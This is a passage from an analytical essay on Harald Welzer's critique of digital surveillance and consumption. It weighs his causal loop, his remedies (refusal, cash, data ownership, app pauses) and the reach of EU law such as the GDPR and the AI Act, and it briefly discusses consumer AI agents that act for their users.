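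However, people can depend on an arrangement that benefits them. Zurawski compares the platforms with Chaux, an eighteenth-century French settlement laid out so that managers could watch the workers of a royal saltworks. Industrial companies later combined such control with care. The steelmaker Alfred Krupp provided his workers with housing and, in some cases, generous medical care and schools. But he also controlled the shops, and workers lost their homes if they lost their jobs, which made it harder to leave. Zurawski sees today's equivalent in the person whose friends are all on Instagram. Workers in such settlements still formed trade unions, so comfort and dependence did not destroy their ability to resist.

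### Are consumption and surveillance the same thing?

A heading in chapter 5 calls consumption the gateway to surveillance. This is right, but the publisher's description of the book goes too far in saying that the two are identical in the smart dictatorship. Someone who buys bread with cash leaves little data, and a police camera films people who are buying nothing. Online, though, a single click both places an order and records it. Zurawski adds that surveillance can itself be the product, as when people pay for a watch that monitors their sleep or cameras that monitor their home.

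Welzer relies on this connection for the loop in his first chapter. In that loop, consumption leads through resource use, inequality and conflict to surveillance, which leads through personalised influence to more consumption. He does argue for the ecological part, explaining that today's emissions will change the climate decades from now and connecting refugees with war, lost land and rising food prices. He puts the delay at 30 to 50 years, which is probably too long. Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira estimated in 2014 that an emission of carbon dioxide has its greatest warming effect after about ten years.

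He only asserts the other links, at least in that chapter. One is that inequality and conflict lead to terrorism. Another is that a single complex of companies and the state both controls citizens and influences what they buy. The documents Snowden leaked showed data passing from companies to intelligence agencies, but Welzer's loop works only if surveillance that began as a response to terrorism ends up serving advertisers.

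The last link in Welzer's chain of causes is the weakest. Personalised advertising may persuade a woman to buy one brand of mattress instead of another, but if she needed a mattress anyway, total consumption stays the same. The advertising experiments measured sales for particular advertisers, so they cannot show that people buy more overall. Unless people do, the chain doesn't form a loop.

### Who gains

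In Welzer's neo-feudalism, the owners of capital and data gain. His argument starts from scarcity. When a resource runs short, its price rises, which hurts most people and benefits those who control it. The book reproduces a Bob Mankoff cartoon in which a speaker concedes that the end of the world will be full of horrors but expects unprecedented opportunities for profit just before it.

This works for land and raw materials, but it doesn't explain the power of data, which are becoming more plentiful. Google's advantage comes from its many users, whose searches help it improve a product that then attracts more users. That is a familiar monopoly problem, and it doesn't require a shortage.

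Welzer's example of someone who would welcome the new order is Peter Thiel, an investor who has lost faith in democracy. According to Hesse, who cites pages 186 to 188 of the book, Thiel objects that democratic laws get in the way of entrepreneurs. Hesse adds that Thiel opposes wealth taxes, approves of monopolies such as Google because he considers them efficient, and supports the Seasteading Institute, which wants to build artificial islands outside the territory of any state. But wanting to move to an artificial island seems hard to reconcile with being a feudal lord, because a lord needs subjects and Thiel would be leaving them behind.

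Thiel has since used more conventional means, giving about $15 million to support J. D. Vance's 2022 campaign for the US Senate. Vance became vice-president in January 2025. This is better evidence for Welzer's argument than the islands are, because Thiel was using his wealth within democratic procedures. But it is evidence about money rather than data, and Vance still needed people to vote for him.

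Zurawski also speaks of a return to feudalism, but in his account the users are the lords. They command voice assistants and, through their phones, couriers, cleaners and drivers, many of whom have low pay and little protection. Both accounts can be true of the same person, who can order an assistant about all day while the company that runs it profits from the recordings. But Welzer's version leaves out the workers, who resemble serfs more than the users do.

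### Agents that act for their users

When Welzer described a phone that orders food before its owner is hungry, it was a caricature. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots for its more expensive subscriptions in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without being prompted, through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta offers a competing agent called Muse. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.

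If Zuckerberg's number is right, many people at least want to try delegating, and Welzer was right about the demand. The agents also go a step further than Mühlhoff's microwave. A user who asks for a cheap flight states a purpose and may never see the airline's website. The airline then can't trick the user with a badly placed button, but the company that trains the agent can influence which airlines it considers.

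The number of accounts is weak evidence about freedom. Some people may open one, try the agent once and forget about it, and the total doesn't show how many users let Muse buy things without asking them first. An agent could also make people freer, for instance by cancelling subscriptions that companies have made hard to cancel, or by handling forms for someone who finds reading difficult.

Welzer's fear would be justified if people could not take their affairs back from an agent. Disconnecting an account is easy in the first week, but after an agent has handled someone's contracts and correspondence for five years, its user may no longer know what they have signed or whom they owe money. They would have lost some control over their life although nobody had forbidden them anything. Nobody knows yet whether this will happen, because even the first users of Dots and Muse have had them only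 since about September.

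## Welzer's remedies: refusal, privacy and law

In the undated interview on digital totalitarianism, Welzer advised people to hold on to things that still work without a network. He called cash and direct conversation "bridgeheads" that nobody should give up. He argued that cash escapes total control, so anyone who pays with it disrupts the system a little. People could still legally pay for everything in cash, but he expected them to lose that choice within a few years. He wanted them to organise resistance before then, because people without privacy cannot plan anything in secret.

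Welzer was too pessimistic about cash, though he was right that its use was declining. The Bundesbank found that Germans used it for 74 per cent of everyday payments in 2017 and 51 per cent in 2023. Paying cash also protects privacy less than he suggests. It keeps a purchase out of the records, but the customer's phone still reveals which shop they are in.

### What refusal costs and what it achieves

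Refusing usually hurts the person who refuses more than it hurts the company. Deutsche Bahn, the German state railway, used to ask people buying a saver ticket at the counter for an email address or mobile number. Those who wouldn't give one had to pay more. In July 2025 a Frankfurt court ruled that this broke data protection law, because a railway can carry passengers without knowing their email addresses. A consumer federation with lawyers brought the case, and a single passenger could probably have done little.

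One person's refusal hardly affects prediction either, because the software learns from everyone else. Friends who upload their address books also hand over the number of the person who refused.

Refusal works better when many people join in. In January 2021 millions installed rival messengers such as Signal after WhatsApp announced new terms of use. WhatsApp postponed the terms by three months and then introduced them anyway. West Germans had more success in 1983, when boycott groups across the country opposed a national census. The Constitutional Court suspended the census and then ruled that citizens have a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that they must be able to know what others know about them. But a platform is harder to boycott than the census was, because it collects data every day rather than through a government form due on a set date.

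Welzer does not think private refusal is enough. In *Man muss sich angegriffen fühlen* (2017), an interview mostly about climate policy, he said that many promising alternative projects are far too unpolitical. He wants people to change how they live and also make political demands, including for bans. His model is the smoking ban, which would have been unthinkable thirty years earlier and then changed public life completely. He also rejects the idea that everyone can gain from such changes, because he thinks they come from conflicts that somebody loses.

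In the same interview he said that resistance depends on people noticing how much room they have to act, and that schools should teach children to deviate, although they exist to do the opposite. He has little patience with talk of "courage" in open societies, where people risk little by resisting.

The smoking ban is a good precedent in one respect, because it changed people's behaviour when information had failed to. Smokers knew that smoking was bad for them and carried on, much as people now download apps they distrust. But the ban had an advantage that data protection lacks, because non-smokers could smell the smoke that harmed them.

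### Ecker's charge of inconsistency

In her review, *Harald Welzer*, Brigitte Ecker accuses Welzer of doing what he blames the supposedly thoughtless masses for. She points out that no author or publisher has to sell through Amazon, and that any good bookshop can order a book. She also asks whether universities wouldn't have to switch off learning platforms such as Moodle, and libraries go back to card catalogues and microfiche, if people followed his proposals consistently, and what would happen to the websites where people find second-hand books.

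Welzer seems not to have answered Ecker directly, but in *Man muss sich angegriffen fühlen* he said that nobody ever stands outside a system and that it would be hubris to think one could simply leave. That is a fair defence of someone who has no alternative, but an author with a large publisher has alternatives. German and Austrian law also fixes book prices, so his readers would have paid the same at a local bookshop. Still, fewer people would have read his warning about Amazon if he had kept the book off the site, and it is not obvious that he chose wrongly.

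The point about library catalogues applies only to someone who wants to abolish digital technology. Ecker finds that attitude mainly at the end of the book, but by 2021 Welzer clearly did not hold it. He told LfDI Baden-Württemberg that it would be stupid to be against a tool, and that its effect depends on how people use it. An algorithm that recognises tumours is built much like one that recognises faces, but he thought a democracy should welcome the first and had no use for the second. He said that self-driving cars solve no transport or environmental problems, whereas software can run on-demand public minibuses. Asked how to be a responsible citizen online, he named Rezo, a YouTuber who had attacked the governing parties, and the school strikers of Fridays for Future, who organised through social media.

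Welzer proposes that society decide politically whether it needs a given use. His own verdicts show how hard this would be. Face recognition can find a missing child or a fugitive, so his verdict of "no use at all" is wrong, and a majority might well vote to allow the technology.

### Who owns the data?

Welzer's most radical proposal is to make data the property of the person they come from, so that nobody else, least of all a private company, could appropriate them. He offered this as an alternative to adding one rule after another, complaining to LfDI Baden-Württemberg that governments never catch up that way because the technology is always ahead of them. He said a great many business models would then be impossible, or companies would have to ask what the data cost.

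A search engine, for example, now stores the queries it answers and later makes money from them. If a query belonged to the user, the company could answer it but would then have to delete it or agree on terms for keeping it. This would put the burden on the company that wants to keep the query rather than on the user who objects.

But people who own their data can sell it, and the price would probably be low. Facebook took in roughly $75 per European user in 2023. Even if it had passed on all of that, each user would have received about $6 a month. Someone who already gives their data away is unlikely to refuse that amount, especially if they are short of money.

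A moderator put a version of this to Welzer in 2021, asking whether privacy would become a privilege of people who could afford it. He answered that people always raise the social question just when somebody wants to change something. In debates on sustainability, he said, people who would never help the poor suddenly worry that the poor won't be able to buy steak. That may be true of some who raise the question, but it doesn't answer it. Stefan Brink, the data protection commissioner, pointed out that Apple already charges high prices for devices that leave users' data alone, which excludes people who can't afford them. Welzer replied that in an unequal society there is a social question everywhere.

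His reply to the moderator had also contained a better answer. He doubted that data should be tradable at all, and compared them to air, which nobody should appropriate privately. This changes the proposal considerably, because an owner who may not sell has something closer to a personal right than to property. Nobody owns air, so the vote is a better comparison, since citizens may use it as they like but cannot sell it. Such a right would deal with the problem that the poor would be the first to sell, and companies could no longer simply pay for data.

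Either version has trouble with data that come from more than one person. A message has a sender and a recipient, and a genetic test also reveals something about the customer's brother. When a company guesses that a woman is pregnant, it produces that guess itself, partly from the behaviour of thousands of other women. In 2019, Germany's government-appointed Data Ethics Commission advised against ownership of data.

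Welzer also allows exceptions. He would let health authorities use data in the public interest, with trustees managing access. When Brink said that employees' vaccination status was their own business, even in a pandemic, Welzer said he favoured an exception. That view is reasonable, but it means his earlier claim, "it belongs to me, full stop", is evidently not absolute.

### The Council for Digital Ecology

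Welzer pursues these ideas through the Council for Digital Ecology, which began in 2020 and has had him as a spokesman. The council treats digitalisation as an ecosystem because changes in the economy, politics, health and people's minds affect one another. Its fifteen members in 2021 included Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club (a hackers' association), a Green member of parliament and a manager from the large online retailer Otto.

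Before the election that year, the Rat für Digitale Ökologie published a programme, *Deutschland braucht eine nachhaltige Digitalpolitik*. The council wanted the state to own digital infrastructure such as fibre networks and to have first refusal when operators sell. A digital ministry would set strategy, and a new agency would analyse and classify algorithms. Public authorities, which spend at least €260 billion a year on purchases, would use that money to promote open-source software and energy-saving equipment. At least 30 per cent of digital orders would go to start-ups, smaller firms and European suppliers. Citizens could store their privacy preferences once instead of answering every cookie notice.

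Some of this has happened. Germany has had a digital ministry since May 2025. Its first minister previously ran a chain of electronics shops. An ordinance on services that store cookie preferences took effect in April 2025, but websites do not have to respect those preferences.

The programme is less strict about data than its spokesman was. It would let citizens decide who may use which data for which purpose, but it would also give researchers and public bodies access by law to data held by companies, and let towns and other industries use data from private cars. Welzer had objected to anyone taking the data at all, whereas the Rat für Digitale Ökologie mostly objects that the wrong people profit from them.

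Public ownership also carries a risk by Welzer's own standard. He asks readers to imagine what a persecuting government could do with today's records. Such a government would find it easier to take over networks and data collections that the state already ran. Trustees independent of the government would help for a while, but the Nazis soon brought independent bodies under their control.

In the Allianz Foundation's *Council for Digital Ecology* (2023), an interview published by one of the council's funders, Welzer added more practical measures. Platform companies want people to stay as long as possible, which he thought encouraged addiction and more consumption. He said the law could make apps pause briefly when someone opens them or keeps scrolling. He also wanted a public European network that could keep up with the commercial ones, and suggested breaking up the big companies, although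 he saw no political will to do it.

The pause is his best-tested idea. David Grüning and colleagues (2023) studied 280 users of an app that makes people wait before opening apps such as Instagram, then asks whether they still want to. The users gave up on 36 per cent of attempts, and after six weeks they were trying to open those apps 37 per cent less often than in the first week. They had chosen to install the pausing app, so people forced to pause might just get annoyed. But the pause takes only a few seconds, and users can still open whatever they want.

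A public network would be much harder to establish, because people join networks that their friends already use. The EU's data protection supervisor opened a small one for European institutions in 2022 and closed it two years later, when no other institution would take it over.

### What Welzer says about AI

Welzer's more recent statements focus less on stored data and more on intelligence. In *Gestalten WIR unsere Zukunft*, an undated essay published by the Catholic diocese of Linz, he calls artificial intelligence the next ominous promise of salvation. He argues that it cannot be intelligent, because human brains exist primarily to keep a body alive and work with constant feedback from it, whereas AI has neither a body nor a will to survive.

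This explains where human intelligence came from, but it doesn't show that nothing else can reason. A program without a body can still find an error in a contract. Little in the essay depends on whether AI can reason, though, because Welzer himself says that AI can undermine the basis of living together even if it is completely unintelligent. He writes that capitalism first exploited soil, water and fossil fuels, and now exploits people's inner worlds. Loneliness grows as people sit alone in front of screens and communicate with algorithms that only simulate human communication. His remedy is physical places where people can meet, talk, argue, sing or just hang around.

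The speaker page *Harald Welzer* for Digital X, a business fair run by Deutsche Telekom, summarises his concerns as of 2026 without quoting him. They are that democracy may be losing citizens who can make informed judgements, and that digital media may be altering young people's brains in an uncontrolled experiment. The first is the old worry about self-incapacitation, while the second is newer and so far has weaker support. Jack Miller and colleagues (2023) examined data on nearly 12,000 American children and found no meaningful link between screen time and how their brain networks were organised.

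Welzer's diagnosis has therefore shifted, though he has not replaced it. In 2016 he saw the danger in others knowing everything about a person, while in the essay he sees it in a person having nobody left to talk to except software. The remedy has shifted too, since a choir or a café protects people from loneliness but doesn't protect their data. Both versions still depend on democracy, which the essay calls the central condition for people to make plans and find allies. Welzer probably wouldn't have written that about a state he considered already a dictatorship.

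### How far European law goes

Welzer asked in 2021 who had ever said that companies could appropriate his data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, nobody may process personal data without a legal ground, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. On paper, this is already close to the starting point he wants, but companies can argue for a long time about whether they have such a ground.

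Facebook's owner, Meta, first argued that its contract with users covered personalised advertising. The Irish regulator rejected this and fined it €390 million in January 2023. Meta then relied on its legitimate interests, until an EU Court of Justice judgment made that untenable too. In November 2023 it offered Europeans a choice between consenting and paying at least €9.99 a month, which was the two-class privacy that the moderator had described to Welzer. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for this, about half a day's revenue, under a separate law on large platforms. In December 2025 the Commission announced that users would get an option that uses less personal data from January 2026. This came nearly eight years after the GDPR took effect, which supports Welzer's complaint that rules lag behind, but the rules did eventually change what a very powerful company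 offers.

The law has moved furthest on scoring. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents or a law permits it. For years credit agencies could say that they made no decisions because they only supplied a score to the bank.

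The EU Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. A woman had been unable to get a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which would not tell her how it weighted her data. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It went further in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian phone company that had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a company claiming trade secrets must let a court or regulator weigh them. These rulings largely answer the objection that people cannot inspect their scores. A bank can still avoid Article 22 by having an employee genuinely examine each case, but encouraging such review is largely the article's purpose.

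The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain uses since February 2025. One is scoring people on their behaviour or character if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. This ban applies to companies as well as governments, so the system Welzer expected in China would be illegal in Germany. The Act also bans manipulative techniques, but only if they seriously impair a person's ability to decide, make them do something they would not otherwise have done, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

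In the case of the sleepless customer from Hanover, the insurer that raised her premium because of her online habits would face legal trouble, because it needs a legal ground for using health data and its scoring of her might also be prohibited. The shop would have to tell her that software had personalised her price. The mattress advertisement at three in the morning would almost certainly be legal, since ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, according to the AI Act's preamble. Yet Welzer cares most about this kind of advertisement, a friendly offer that arrives before the customer knows she wants it.

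The rules may also get looser. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would make it easier to justify automated decisions under a contract, even where a human could have made them. It also proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring and pricing health insurance, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

Neither law restricts intelligence services much, because national security remains with the member states. It is therefore up to the Bundestag to address Welzer's anger about the BND and Pegasus. And no law can bind a future government that is willing to abolish it. For the people Welzer had in mind, who would have to hide, the most useful parts of the GDPR are probably the rules that require companies to collect only the data they need and delete them when they no longer need them, because a persecutor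 cannot use records that have already been erased. However, the coalition that took office in Berlin in 2025 has agreed that internet providers should have to keep a record of their customers' IP addresses for three months.
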